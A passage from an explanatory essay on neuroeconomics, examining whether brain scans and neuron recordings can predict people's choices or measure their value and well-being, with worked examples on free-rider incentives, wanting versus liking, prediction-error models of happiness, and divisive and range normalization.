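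Some of the evidence fits this well. Responses in the nucleus accumbens were more alike from person to person than those in the medial prefrontal cortex. In the crowdfunding experiment, the scanned group's choices forecast those of the quarter of the online sample most similar to them in traits such as age and sex, but not those of the least similar quarter. The scanned group's nucleus accumbens activity forecast the choices of both quarters. The evidence from the videos is weaker, because the scanned group's choices did not forecast the behavior of even the people most like them.

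The comparison also rests on few items, about 36 projects and 32 videos, judging by the standard errors that Genevsky and colleagues report. The online samples' preferences correlated only weakly (0.12 and 0.24) with how the same projects and videos had done in actual markets.

If the explanation is right, the signal predicts strangers' choices well because it leaves out much of what is specific to the person in the scanner. That would limit its use for finding out what one particular person prefers.

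*Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* compares brain readings with viewers' own predictions. Viewers watched videos of entrepreneurs' pitches while EEG recorded the difference in alpha rhythm, a fairly slow brain wave, between the left and right sides of the front of the head. The average difference for each pitch had a correlation of 0.66 with the amount the entrepreneur went on to raise. The viewers' predictions of who would get a deal had a correlation of 0.46. The reported significance levels imply only 14 pitches, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

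Another reason for caution is that results can depend on which brain rhythm is tested. *From metric to model*, an article on predicting consumer behaviour from brain data, describes an earlier study that tested the same kind of left-right difference in three rhythms. Only the fast gamma rhythm, not alpha, was significantly related to what people were willing to pay. If different rhythms succeed in different studies, some of the successes may be due to chance, because testing several rhythms gives more opportunities to find a link.

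### Using a weak reading to keep people honest

A brain reading that is barely better than a guess can still be useful for discouraging lying. Rangel's remark about scanning people before building a highway came out of an experiment described in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues, 2009). The experiment was on public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they pay.

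Suppose five neighbours could hire a security guard for $25. Four value the guard at $9 each and one at $1, so hiring the guard would leave the group $12 better off. They agree to split the cost in proportion to what each says the guard is worth. A neighbour who honestly says $9 pays about $6.08. If she says $1 instead, she pays 86 cents, and the group still hires the guard because the reported values add up to $29. But if the others do the same, the total falls below $25 and nobody gets a guard. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

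Ideally, the rules for making such decisions would have four properties:

- The group provides the good exactly when its members value it at more than it costs.
- Telling the truth is each member's best strategy, whatever the others do.
- The members' payments exactly cover the cost.
- Nobody expects to lose by taking part.

In the 1970s, economists proved that no set of rules can guarantee all four if it relies only on what people report. Krajbich and colleagues avoided this limit by also using brain activity. In each round, a volunteer in the scanner saw how much an imaginary public good was worth to her, either $8 to $10 (high) or $0 to $2 (low). She then saw the size of her group and the cost, which was always $5 per member, and reported her value as high or low. The group provided the good if the reported values added up to more than the cost, counting each high value as $9 and each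 low value as $1. A computer program, the classifier, later used her brain activity from when she saw her value to guess whether it was high or low.

If the group did provide it, each member's payment depended on both her report and the classifier's guess:

| | Classifier guesses high | Classifier guesses low |
|---|---|---|
| She reports high | pays $1 | pays $16 |
| She reports low | pays $30 | receives $20 |

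The members then shared any surplus or shortfall equally.

Suppose the classifier is right 60% of the time, and a volunteer's value is high. Her average payment is:

if she is honest: 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7

if she lies: 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10

Honesty therefore saves her $3 on average, before the group shares out the difference. If her value is low, honesty costs her nothing on average and lying costs her $10. These sums assume that the group provides the good whatever she reports, but honesty is also her best strategy when her report decides whether the group provides it. Someone with a high value would gain by lying only if the classifier's accuracy fell below about 55%.

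A simpler bet shows why an even weaker signal could be enough. If someone could save $4 by lying about her value, the organisers could pay her F dollars when the classifier's guess agrees with her report and charge her F dollars when it doesn't. With a classifier that is right 60% of the time, an honest person gains 0.2F on average and a liar loses 0.2F. Lying therefore costs 0.4F, which is more than the $4 it saves if F is above $10. With a classifier that is right 51% of the time, lying costs only 0.04F, so F has to be above $100. Any accuracy above 50% is enough if F is large enough. The organisers can also charge a flat fee equal to an honest person's average gain, so that she breaks even on average.

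### How general is the result?

In a doctoral thesis, Krajbich (2011) proved a much more general version. Someone who reports her value is in effect also predicting how the scanner is likely to read her. Statisticians already knew how to reward predictions so that people expect to earn the most by stating the probabilities they believe. The organisers can add such a reward to any existing rules and increase it until the average loss from lying is larger than anything a lie could gain.

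This makes honesty the best strategy only if each possible value gives the scanner's readings different odds. The theorem also guarantees that nobody expects to lose by taking part, but only if no value's odds are a blend of the odds for other values. Suppose a scanner gives a "high" reading to 40% of people with low values, 50% with medium values and 60% with high values. The odds for medium values are then an even blend of the other two, so the guarantee against expected losses doesn't apply.

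The theorem also assumes a finite list of possible values. When two values are very close, the scanner's readings for them are nearly identical, so the organisers need enormous stakes to deter someone from reporting one instead of the other. If values can differ by any amount, however small, no stakes are large enough, and Krajbich expects only an approximate version of the result to hold.

Finally, people have to care only about their average winnings. Many people dislike risk, and dislike losses even more, so they might refuse a gamble that costs them nothing on average. Better readings would help, because the organisers could then make the gamble smaller.

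In the theorem, pupil size, tension in facial muscles or records of past behaviour could replace the brain scan, as long as they carry some information about people's values and people cannot see or manipulate them. So even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would show only that the signal was correlated with value, which is much less than a measure requires.

### What happened in the experiment

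Ten people took part in the main experiment, and each made 50 decisions. Krajbich and colleagues truthfully told them that the classifier had been right 60% of the time in an earlier experiment. Participants with high values reported them honestly 99.5% of the time, and those with low values 96.5% of the time. The groups obtained 93% of the surplus (the total value of the goods minus their cost) that would have been possible if the organisers had known everyone's values.

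In theory, the best rules without scans would have obtained 23% while preserving the other three properties. Groups rarely get the good under these rules. A group of ten gets it only half the time when nine members have high values, and about 2% of the time when six do, even though six is enough to make the good worthwhile.

The groups used only the reports to decide whether to provide the good, and the classifier's guesses affected only how much each person paid, so the 93% is not evidence that the scanner worked well. The classifier was right 56% of the time, with a standard error of four percentage points, so it may have been no better than chance.

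People were honest because of what they believed about the classifier and the payoffs. They got no feedback during the experiment, and when Krajbich and colleagues asked them afterwards to guess the classifier's accuracy, they guessed 64% on average. The instructions had also told them, with worked calculations, that honesty would earn them the most. Krajbich defends this as normal practice in experiments with complicated payoffs, because otherwise researchers can't tell a deliberate lie from a misunderstanding. But it makes the experiment weak evidence about what people would do if they had to work out the incentives themselves.

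At 56% accuracy, the incentives were much weaker than the volunteers thought. An honest person with a high value would have saved only 40 cents on average, instead of $3. In a group of five where three people had high values, someone with a low value would expect to gain 20 cents by taking part if the classifier were 60% accurate, but to lose 64 cents if it were 56% accurate. The volunteers could not opt out of a round, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would have wanted to.

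Krajbich later gave 50 students that option, using a computer-generated signal that was right 80% of the time in place of a scanner. All of them voted to use the scheme when their value was high, but 22% voted against it when their value was low, although they could expect to gain from it. A second follow-up, with 30 students, also used a simulated signal but had 20 possible values. Students understated their values by 5.5 points on average without the signal and hardly understated them with it. Groups achieved 88% of the best possible payoff without the signal and 99.95% with it. This improvement is much smaller than the one from 23% to 93%, partly because the rules in this comparison did not have to make honesty the best strategy. These experiments support the design of the payments, but they did not test whether a scanner could supply signals as good as the simulated ones.

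This method would be hard to apply to a real highway. Krajbich and colleagues assigned the values themselves, and each was either high or low. A volunteer might see $9.36 on her screen in one round and $1.20 in another, and the classifier only had to distinguish the high numbers from the low ones. It may have detected the size of the number she read rather than anything about what she wanted. People who might use a highway aren't shown such a number, and the amounts they would pay differ by much finer steps.

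Someone might also learn to fake a reading. Krajbich and colleagues point out that honest volunteers earn more when the classifier is accurate, so they have no reason to make their brain activity noisier. But a volunteer with a high value who learned to imitate the brain activity of someone with a low value could report a low value and collect $20. The general theorem assumes that nobody can do this.

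Cost is easier to deal with, because the organisers don't have to scan everybody. Krajbich suggests scanning randomly chosen people after they have made their reports, and raising the payments that depend on the scans to compensate. If the organisers scan one person in ten, they have to multiply those payments by ten. The average incentive stays the same, but a penalty of $30 becomes $300.

All these studies check predictions from brain readings against information from outside the brain. Smith and colleagues use the snacks people picked or the ratings they gave, Genevsky and colleagues use what people chose online, and Krajbich and colleagues use the amounts the researchers had assigned. If a scan predicts that a volunteer will choose the apple and she takes the crisps, the prediction counts as wrong, even if she regrets the crisps a minute later. A scanner that scored perfectly on such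 a test would reproduce people's choices, including their mistakes. The test could not show whether a reading should ever correct a choice, and an AI system that learned from readings selected this way would also learn to predict choices.

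## Does the brain hold one value quantity, and is it wanting, liking or surprise?

Smith and colleagues could use any brain activity that helped them predict snack choices, whether or not it was related to value. Measuring value is harder, because the brain has to contain a value quantity for the scanner to measure. Many neuroeconomists assume that the brain gives each option a number on a single scale, compares the numbers and chooses the option with the highest. Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that brains do not usually choose this way. Even if they do, a reading might reflect how strongly a reward attracts someone, how much she enjoys it, or how far it exceeds what she expected.

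### Choosing without computing values

Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean a number that belongs to a single option, regardless of the alternatives, on a cardinal scale that covers food, water, free time and everything else. Neuroeconomists call such a scale a common currency. Hayden and Niv accept that people may be able to work out such values when they need to, but doubt that they often do.

Someone who can have either an orange or a car doesn't need to put a value on each. If she is very thirsty she may take the orange, and if she has to get across town she takes the car. Simple rules can settle harder choices too. Suppose a woman comparing two flats takes the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than $100, and otherwise takes the larger one. She sees three flats:

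| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 50 m² |
| B | $1,080 | 60 m² |
| C | $1,160 | 70 m² |

She picks B over A and C over B, because the rents are close and she chooses by size. But she picks A over C, because A is $160 cheaper. No set of values fits these choices, since B's value would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. Hayden and Niv point out that rules of this general kind explain many oddities in how people choose, including some circular preferences. When experimenters let people decide which facts to look up, people tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, rather than adding up the merits of one option at a time.

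An animal can also learn to choose well without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In some learning models, the animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that turned out better than expected, and less likely to repeat one that turned out worse. It may end up always taking the third action, so its tendencies to take the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. No other action would get it more juice. But a scientist who found these tendencies in its brain and mistook them for values would conclude that the fourth action was worthless.

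People may sometimes learn like this. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, volunteers learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought penalties less often. When they then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the penalised ones, they tended to pick the penalised one, which they had learned to favour over the option it was paired with. Someone who had learned the value of each option would have done the opposite. But the result isn't decisive, because a brain that computes values and rescales them relative to the other options could produce the same mistake.

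### What else could the neurons be doing?

Hayden and Niv also have to explain why so many neurons fire in step with value. They compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a site for a hive. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. A scout roughly checks three or four of these and signals to the other bees how good the site seemed. Sites then compete for followers, and the more followers a site has, the more it attracts. Anyone recording the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with site quality, even though no bee had worked out any site's overall value.

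Another possibility is that the neurons identify the options. Suppose a neuron fires at a different, arbitrary rate for each of three juices. The three rates can fall in six possible orders, and in two of them the rate rises or falls steadily with the value of the juice. So a third of such neurons would look like value neurons by chance. This would explain why some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises and others fire less. This explanation works less well for experiments with more options. With six amounts of juice, only one such neuron in 360 would show a steady rise or fall.

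The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who ran some of the best-known of these experiments, replied to Hayden and Niv in *89. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*, an episode of the BJKS Podcast. In 2006 he and John Assad reported recordings from roughly 900 orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys choosing between varying amounts of different juices. The activity of about half of the neurons varied with either the value of a juice or the monkey's choice. Padoa-Schioppa says that perhaps 20 brain areas carry some sort of value signal, but few of them carry both the values a comparison would use and the choice it would produce.

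He accepts that habits work without values and that simple rules may explain some apparent choices. He rejects the ideas that the brain never needs to compute values and that the neural evidence for them is unconvincing, though Hayden and Niv do not say that brains never compute values. He also complains that they attribute choices to preference signals without explaining how those would differ from value signals. This is only partly fair, since the tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 are an example of the difference.

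The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Computing values would help a monkey choose between three drops of apple juice and two of grape juice, because the options are similar and the amounts keep changing. Value neurons found in such experiments are good evidence that the brain can compute values. Experiments in which electrical stimulation shifts monkeys' choices, such as those in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020), support a role for these neurons in choice. But we can learn little from these results about how someone chooses a flat.

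Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Researchers would show a monkey two pictures together, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice, and on other occasions a different picture promising 0.2 millilitres. Neurons that track value should respond equally in both cases, while neurons that identify pictures would not be expected to. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this. In a similar 2026 experiment by Grabenhorst and colleagues, amygdala neurons responded equally to a juice reward and a gamble that monkeys liked equally well, which counts against the idea that those neurons merely identify the options.

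It doesn't settle whether such neurons follow value or only preference, and Hayden and Niv doubt that any experiment could. Suppose that drawing people's attention to a snack makes them pick it more often and makes certain neurons fire more for it. Either the snack has become more valuable to them, or the neurons follow a preference that no longer matches the snack's value. To find out which, researchers would need a measure of value that didn't depend on choices, and there isn't one. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Researchers can still predict choices despite it, but it is a serious obstacle to finding a quantity behind choices that could show when the choices are wrong.

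The orbitofrontal cortex may also do something broader than valuing. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack 2025) describes a rival theory in which this region holds a map of the current task. For someone about to cross a road, the map would include staying on this pavement, reaching the other one and ending up in hospital, along with the chances of getting from one to another. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage are as good as healthy monkeys at learning which objects lead to food, which is odd if the region stores values. But after eating their fill of one food, the damaged monkeys typically keep choosing the object that leads to it, while healthy monkeys switch. On the rival theory, the damaged monkeys have failed to update their map.

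The map theory also has evidence against it, since monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones on a task where they had to keep track of an unmarked strategy. Its supporters accept that the region handles values, but treat value as one part of the map. If they are right, a reading from the region could change because the task has changed, even if the person likes the options as much as before.

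### Goods or actions

*The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca 2022) reviews a further dispute, over whether the brain assigns values to goods or to actions. When someone chooses between a peach and a mango, her brain could compare the two fruits, or it could compare reaching for the peach with reaching for the mango. In 1999 Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher recorded from neurons in a region of monkeys' parietal cortex that helps to control eye movements. The monkeys chose rewards by moving their eyes, and the neurons' firing varied with the size and probability of the reward for each movement. This suggested that the brain assigns values to actions. Padoa-Schioppa's recordings suggested that it assigns them to goods, because the orbitofrontal neurons' firing did not depend on the monkey's movements. Most neuroeconomists came to favour the goods view, and Glimcher has largely accepted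 the evidence for it.

Suppose a woman's brain scan gives a higher reading for an apple on the table than for chocolate on a high shelf. If the signal reflects the value of goods, she prefers apples. If it reflects the value of actions, she may prefer chocolate but not want to climb for it. An economist could treat "chocolate plus a climb" as the option, but then the reading wouldn't predict what she would buy in a shop with both on the counter.

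The evidence that the brain compares goods is weakest where effort matters. Some studies find that the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, combines payoff, probability and effort, but it is unclear whether this region sends information to the orbitofrontal cortex or receives information from it. In a 2019 experiment, Cai and Padoa-Schioppa made monkeys move their eyes further for some options and concluded that the monkeys still compared goods. They acknowledged, though, that choosing can rarely be separated from acting outside a laboratory. The monkey results are also hard to apply to people, because human scans mostly find value signals in the vmPFC, which according to Petracca belongs to a different network from the orbitofrontal cortex and has few connections with it.

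Petracca thinks a model by the neuroscientist Paul Cisek suits everyday choices better. In this model, the brain compares goods and actions at the same time, and each comparison influences the other until they agree. Movements hardly matter when someone is buying a house, so only the comparison of goods remains. But someone choosing a wine may pick up the bottles, read the labels and ask for a taste before she knows what she wants. If Cisek is right, a reading from one brain region during the choice would show only part of what decides it, and might change before the choice is made. Petracca adds that the data fit more than one model, so which model researchers prefer depends partly on their assumptions about how brains work.

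### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge, a psychologist now at the University of Michigan, tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. If dopamine produced the pleasure, drugs that block dopamine should have reduced the licking, but they didn't (Robinson and Berridge, 2024, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*).

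Berridge and his colleagues then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine connections to the rats' striatum. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine there never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. The licking wasn't a fixed reflex, because the rats gaped instead after training gave them an aversion to the taste, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals made them lick more at a different sweet taste. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue or eat more food but didn't make them lick their lips more.

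Berridge concluded that dopamine is responsible for "wanting", the pull that a reward, or a sign of it, exerts on an animal. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. He puts both words in quotation marks because their meanings differ slightly from the everyday ones. For example, someone can want to go to the dentist, in the everyday sense, without feeling any pull towards the place. The experiments clearly show that dopamine affects a rat's pursuit of a reward without affecting its facial reactions. Researchers can only infer what the rat feels from those reactions, which cover only tastes.

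Researchers can ask people to rate how much they want a reward and how much they like it. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which reducing dopamine activity lowered people's ratings of wanting for rewards, including drugs, but not their ratings of liking. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. "Wanting" can also work outside awareness. In one experiment, researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to see. The faces changed how much people wanted a drink afterwards, though people noticed no change in their feelings.

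Robinson and Berridge are reviewing evidence for their own theory, but other laboratories have found similar gaps between wanting and liking. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, people with and without major depression rated foods before and while tasting them. When they first saw pictures of the foods, those with depression wanted them less but did not expect to like them less. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* found that people with the condition reported more wanting than other people in response to sexual material, but no more liking. In both groups, though, wanting and liking rose together as the material became more explicit. Groups can therefore differ in wanting without differing in liking, even when the two rise and fall together from one item to the next, so a brain scan during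 an ordinary choice may be unable to distinguish them.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are as separate as Berridge suggests. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) argues that it would be best for evolution to specify each reward once, for both wanting and liking. A gene that makes sugar a goal has to make an animal work for sugar and also produce an emotion when the animal gets it. This is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together most of the time. But it doesn't rule out that they sometimes separate, because two processes that start from the same goal can still fail independently, as seems to have happened in the rats without dopamine.

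### Surprise

Dopamine neurons are also known for signalling reward prediction error, which is neither wanting nor liking in any simple sense:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a woman starts a new job where the office serves free coffee at ten every morning. The coffee is always worth 10 to her. She expects nothing on the first day, and every day her expectation moves halfway towards what she gets.

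| Day | Expected | Received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.98 | 10 | 0.02 |

By the tenth day the coffee produces almost no signal, although it is as good as ever. If the machine then breaks, she gets a prediction error of about −10. Adding up the errors makes the problem clearer. Ten days of coffee give a total of 19.98, and ten years of it give 20. In general, if her expectation closes a fraction α of the gap each day, the total is

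(last expectation − first expectation) / α

so it depends on how far her expectations have moved and not on how much coffee she has had. Edgeworth's sum would credit her with every cup.

The signal can persist after someone learns to expect a reward. Robinson and Berridge note that dopamine neurons often respond more to a learned sign of a reward than to the reward itself. If the coffee came at unpredictable times, the neurons might respond to its smell in the corridor. A scanner would then record a strong response before she drank any.

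### Does happiness follow surprise?

Prediction errors help people learn, but they also seem to affect how happy people feel, which makes them relevant to welfare. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were right then. Their happiness tracked the rewards they had recently expected and the resulting prediction errors, rather than how much they had earned so far. The result held among 18,420 people who played a version of the task on their phones.

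Their equation for happiness has this form:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × (sure amounts) + w₂ × (expected values) + w₃ × (prediction errors)

Here w₀ is the person's baseline, and the other weights show how strongly each kind of event affects her. The sums run over all rounds so far, and an event from n rounds ago counts γⁿ times as much as one from the current round. Because γ is between 0 and 1, recent rounds count for more.

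People's happiness responded more strongly to prediction errors than to expected values, so w₃ was larger than w₂. The reason this matters is easier to see if we rewrite the effect of a single gamble:

w₂ × expected value + w₃ × (outcome − expected value) = w₃ × outcome − (w₃ − w₂) × expected value

Because w₃ is larger than w₂, a given win makes someone less happy if she had expected more. If the two weights were equal, expectations would cancel out and only the amount won would matter. With w₂ = 0.3 and w₃ = 0.5, a win of 40 cents adds 0.16 on a 0-to-1 happiness scale if the other possible outcome was nothing, since the expected value was 20 cents. It adds only 0.06 if the other possible outcome was a dollar.

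Other researchers have since repeated the experiment. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance, gave 50 people 150 rounds each with 60 questions about happiness, and mostly confirmed the original results. The newest and largest independent test is *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in which 1,142 people, including 116 patients with mood disorders, did the gambling task. Prediction errors again mattered more than expected values in every group. With an added term for gradual drift in mood, the equation accounted for 64 to 69% of the variation in ratings in the groups without a diagnosis and 47% among the patients. These figures measure how well the equation fits ratings after its weights are adjusted to each person,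 which is easier than predicting new ratings.

Wang and colleagues also found that people's happiness responded less to prediction errors if they had more of the traits specific to depression, and slightly more if they had more of the traits specific to anxiety. The links were weak, but they mean the same surprise can change two people's happiness by different amounts.

It is less clear which kind of surprise matters. In Blain and Rutledge's *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), 75 people chose repeatedly between two cars and learned which was more likely to win. Their happiness depended more on how unlikely a win had been than on how many points it brought. If surprise is 1 minus the chance of winning, a win with an 80% chance carries a surprise of 0.2 and a win with a 20% chance carries one of 0.8, whatever the prize. When the odds stayed the same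 throughout, a model based on chances of winning accounted for 58% of the variation in happiness, against 43% for one based on expected points. When the odds kept changing, the figures were 62% and 48%. Someone inferring happiness from reward prediction errors could therefore be using the wrong kind of error.

The brain evidence is consistent with a link between happiness and surprise. Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* reports that activity in the striatum during the gambling task could predict changes in happiness. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a later experiment in which a drug that boosts dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. These results need not contradict Berridge, because rating one's happiness after a bet is different from reacting to a taste. A person can be pleased by the news of a win before she has enjoyed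 anything she could buy with the winnings.

It is uncertain how much of this applies outside the laboratory. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues' volunteers left with about €11 on average, and the gambles changed their happiness for minutes. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* attributes ordinary moods to the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes, but the studies it cites linking mood to sports results and sunshine are correlational. The equation also takes a person's baseline happiness, w₀, as given. Having good friends or living with constant pain might affect that baseline far more than anything that happens in the game.

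### Which signal would measure welfare?

Hedonists would be most interested in liking, since it is the signal closest to pleasure. But lip-licking is a reaction to taste, and hedonists also count feelings such as relief, boredom and grief. A scan taken while someone decides whether to buy a milkshake reflects, at best, how much she expects to enjoy it. To measure liking, researchers would have to scan her while she drank it and show that the signal tracked her enjoyment whether or not the milkshake surprised her.

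Wanting can be a misleading measure of well-being even for preference theorists, for whom it seems a natural choice, because the pull of a reward is often strongest when someone doesn't have it. A hungry woman walking past a bakery may show a very high reading, but on the preference theory she is better off only if she gets the bread. Adding up readings of wanting would count every unmet craving as a benefit to her. The pull can also conflict with what she wants on reflection. If she has decided to give up cake but the smell still draws her in, most preference theorists would go by her decision, or at least take it into account.

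Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, raises a more basic doubt about matching neural value to desire. Philosophers usually explain actions by beliefs and desires, as in "she wanted coffee and thought there was some in the kitchen". Hartner argues that neuroscientists instead use quantities such as subjective value, which probably won't translate into everyday beliefs and desires. He doesn't conclude that desires are unreal. But if he is right, even a signal that predicted every choice a person made would not show what she desired. A preference theorist would need a further argument to connect the signal to her desires.

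Prediction error does not correspond to any of the three standard theories of welfare. A hedonist might care about it because it affects momentary happiness, but using it as a target would reward bad forecasts. Suppose a train is going to be ten minutes late. Passengers will be pleasantly surprised if the railway announces a delay of 20 minutes, and annoyed if it announces five. The first announcement would produce the better reading, although the passengers get home at the same time either way. For an objective-list theorist who counts knowledge among the goods of life, the target could reduce welfare as well as fail to measure it. Someone who understands her world well will have fewer prediction errors, both positive and negative, so a government that tried to maximise the positive ones would have a reason to keep her ignorant.

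## What does context normalization do to a value reading?

Even if neuroscientists agreed on one signal to measure and could record it without error, their reading for an apple would still depend on what else was on offer and what the person had been offered in the last few minutes. Because of this context normalization, ranking two snacks by their readings can give the right order when someone sees them together but the wrong order when she sees them on separate occasions.

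### Why neurons rescale

A neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, and Wu and Glimcher put its physical ceiling at about 1,000 spikes per second. Within those limits, the same neurons may have to help someone choose both a sandwich and a house. If they used one fixed scale, on which a $300,000 house produced 100 spikes per second, a sandwich worth $2 more than another would add less than a thousandth of a spike per second. Firing varies randomly by far more than that, so the neurons would be almost no help in choosing between the sandwiches.

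A more precise brain would need more energy. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, points out that the brain already uses about 400 of the 2,000 kilocalories a person eats in a day. If ten times the precision took ten times the energy, people would have to eat nearly three times as much.

It is more efficient for a neuron to concentrate its available precision on the values that come up most often. In one of Glimcher's illustrations, most rewards are worth around 15 on a scale from 0 to 50. A neuron adapted to these rewards fires at half its top rate only when the reward is between 13 and 17, while a neuron that spreads its precision evenly can fire at half its top rate for any reward between 20 and 43.

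The benefit can be large. Rustichini, Padoa-Schioppa and two colleagues estimated it for monkeys choosing between juices in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017). On a scale where perfect choices lose no value and random choices lose 100%, the monkeys lost about 5%. The researchers then simulated monkeys whose choices were a tenth as sharp, to imitate neurons stuck on a much wider range of values, and the loss rose to 55%.

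### Two formulas

The best-known account of the rescaling is divisive normalization, which neuroscientists first worked out for vision. If V_i is the value of option i, the neurons for that option respond at the rate

R_i = K × V_i / (σ + ΣV_j)

where ΣV_j is the total value of all the options on offer, including option i. K is an upper limit on the total response. The constant σ sets how quickly the response approaches that limit: when the options are worth σ in total, the total response is half of K.

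Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found this pattern in the eye-movement area of monkeys' parietal cortex. Each neuron there responds to targets in one part of the visual field. Its firing depended on the values of both the target in that part and targets elsewhere, and the formula described this relationship closely. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) derives the same formula by assuming that a group of neurons shares a fixed total amount of activity and holds some of it in reserve. This derivation explains why a brain might rescale values this way, but it doesn't add to the evidence that brains do.

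The main alternative is range adaptation:

R = K × (V − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

Here K is a single neuron's top firing rate, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest values in the current context. Evidence for this formula comes from recordings of orbitofrontal neurons in Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory. Within a session, a neuron's firing rate rose almost linearly with the amount on offer of the juice it tracked. When the experimenters used a wider range of amounts, the slope became proportionally shallower, so the neuron still used its whole firing range.

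When someone adds a middling option to a set, divisive normalization lowers the reading for every other option, because the total goes up. But range adaptation doesn't change the other readings, since the best and worst options stay the same.

### Comparing readings from different contexts

Take divisive normalization with K = 100 and σ = 10, and suppose we know what each item is really worth to someone.

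| What she sees | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| An item worth 20, alone | 100 × 20 / (10 + 20) | 66.7 |
| An item worth 5, alone | 100 × 5 / (10 + 5) | 33.3 |
| An item worth 20, beside one worth 70 | 100 × 20 / (10 + 90) | 20 |
| An item worth 70, beside one worth 20 | 100 × 70 / (10 + 90) | 70 |

The item worth 20 gives a reading of 66.7 when it is alone and 20 when it is beside the better item. Anyone who compared that reading of 20 with the 33.3 from the item worth 5 would wrongly conclude that she preferred the item worth 5. A machine trained on raw readings would learn the same mistake.

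Readings from a single set are much more reliable. Both items in a pair have the same denominator, so the readings of 20 and 70 preserve the order and ratio of the two values. This helps explain why scans can predict choices within one experiment even though their raw numbers mean little outside it.

Range adaptation causes a similar problem. If values in one session run from 0 to 100, an item worth 20 gives a reading of 20. If values in another session run from 0 to 10, an item worth 5 gives a reading of 50.

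### Undoing the scale

With enough information, a researcher could work backwards from readings to values. Adding up the responses to all the options gives

ΣR = K × ΣV / (σ + ΣV)

and solving for the total value gives

ΣV = σ × ΣR / (K − ΣR)

The value of each option is then σ × R_i / (K − ΣR). In the example, the readings of 20 and 70 add up to 90, so the total value is 10 × 90 / 10 = 90, and the formula gives the correct values of 20 and 70 for the two items.

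When the total response is close to its limit, though, a small misreading causes a large error in the estimated value. If the researcher misreads the 90 as 91, she estimates the total value at about 101, and if she misreads it as 89, about 81. A reading of 99 would give 990. For the item worth 20 on its own, the response is only 66.7, and reading it one point too high raises the estimate only to about 21. The correction therefore works worst when the options are very valuable compared with σ.

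Errors in the other quantities matter too. If K is really 100 but the researcher thinks it is 105, the total value falls from 90 to 60. If she records the response to the item worth 20 but misses the response to its neighbour, she will value the item at 2.5. A wrong σ is less serious as long as σ never changes, because it multiplies every value by the same amount, like a change of units. (It could still spoil comparisons between people, whose constants may differ.)

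She also has to know which formula applies. Bavard, Palminteri and Kahnt (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, describe eight experiments designed to find out, with 500 participants in total. In the first, people learned how many points different symbols paid on average. The symbols came in fixed groups, and three of the groups contained a symbol worth about 50 points:

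| Points in the group | Divisive value of the 50 | Range value of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

People then chose between symbols from different groups. If they had learned values through divisive normalization, they should have chosen the symbol worth 50 from the first group much more often than the one worth 50 from the second, but they chose the second at least as often. Range normalization fitted better across the experiments, though people valued mid-value symbols even less than it predicts.

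This is good evidence against the simple divisive formula for values that people learn from rewards. But the experiments did not record brain activity, and people may value newly learned symbols differently from familiar snacks. The choice of formula affects what a researcher has to know. To undo range adaptation, she needs the best and worst values in the context, but not the response to every option.

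### What a scanner does not know

In a laboratory, experimenters control what people see. Even so, they can't be sure which options a person's brain is using as the context.

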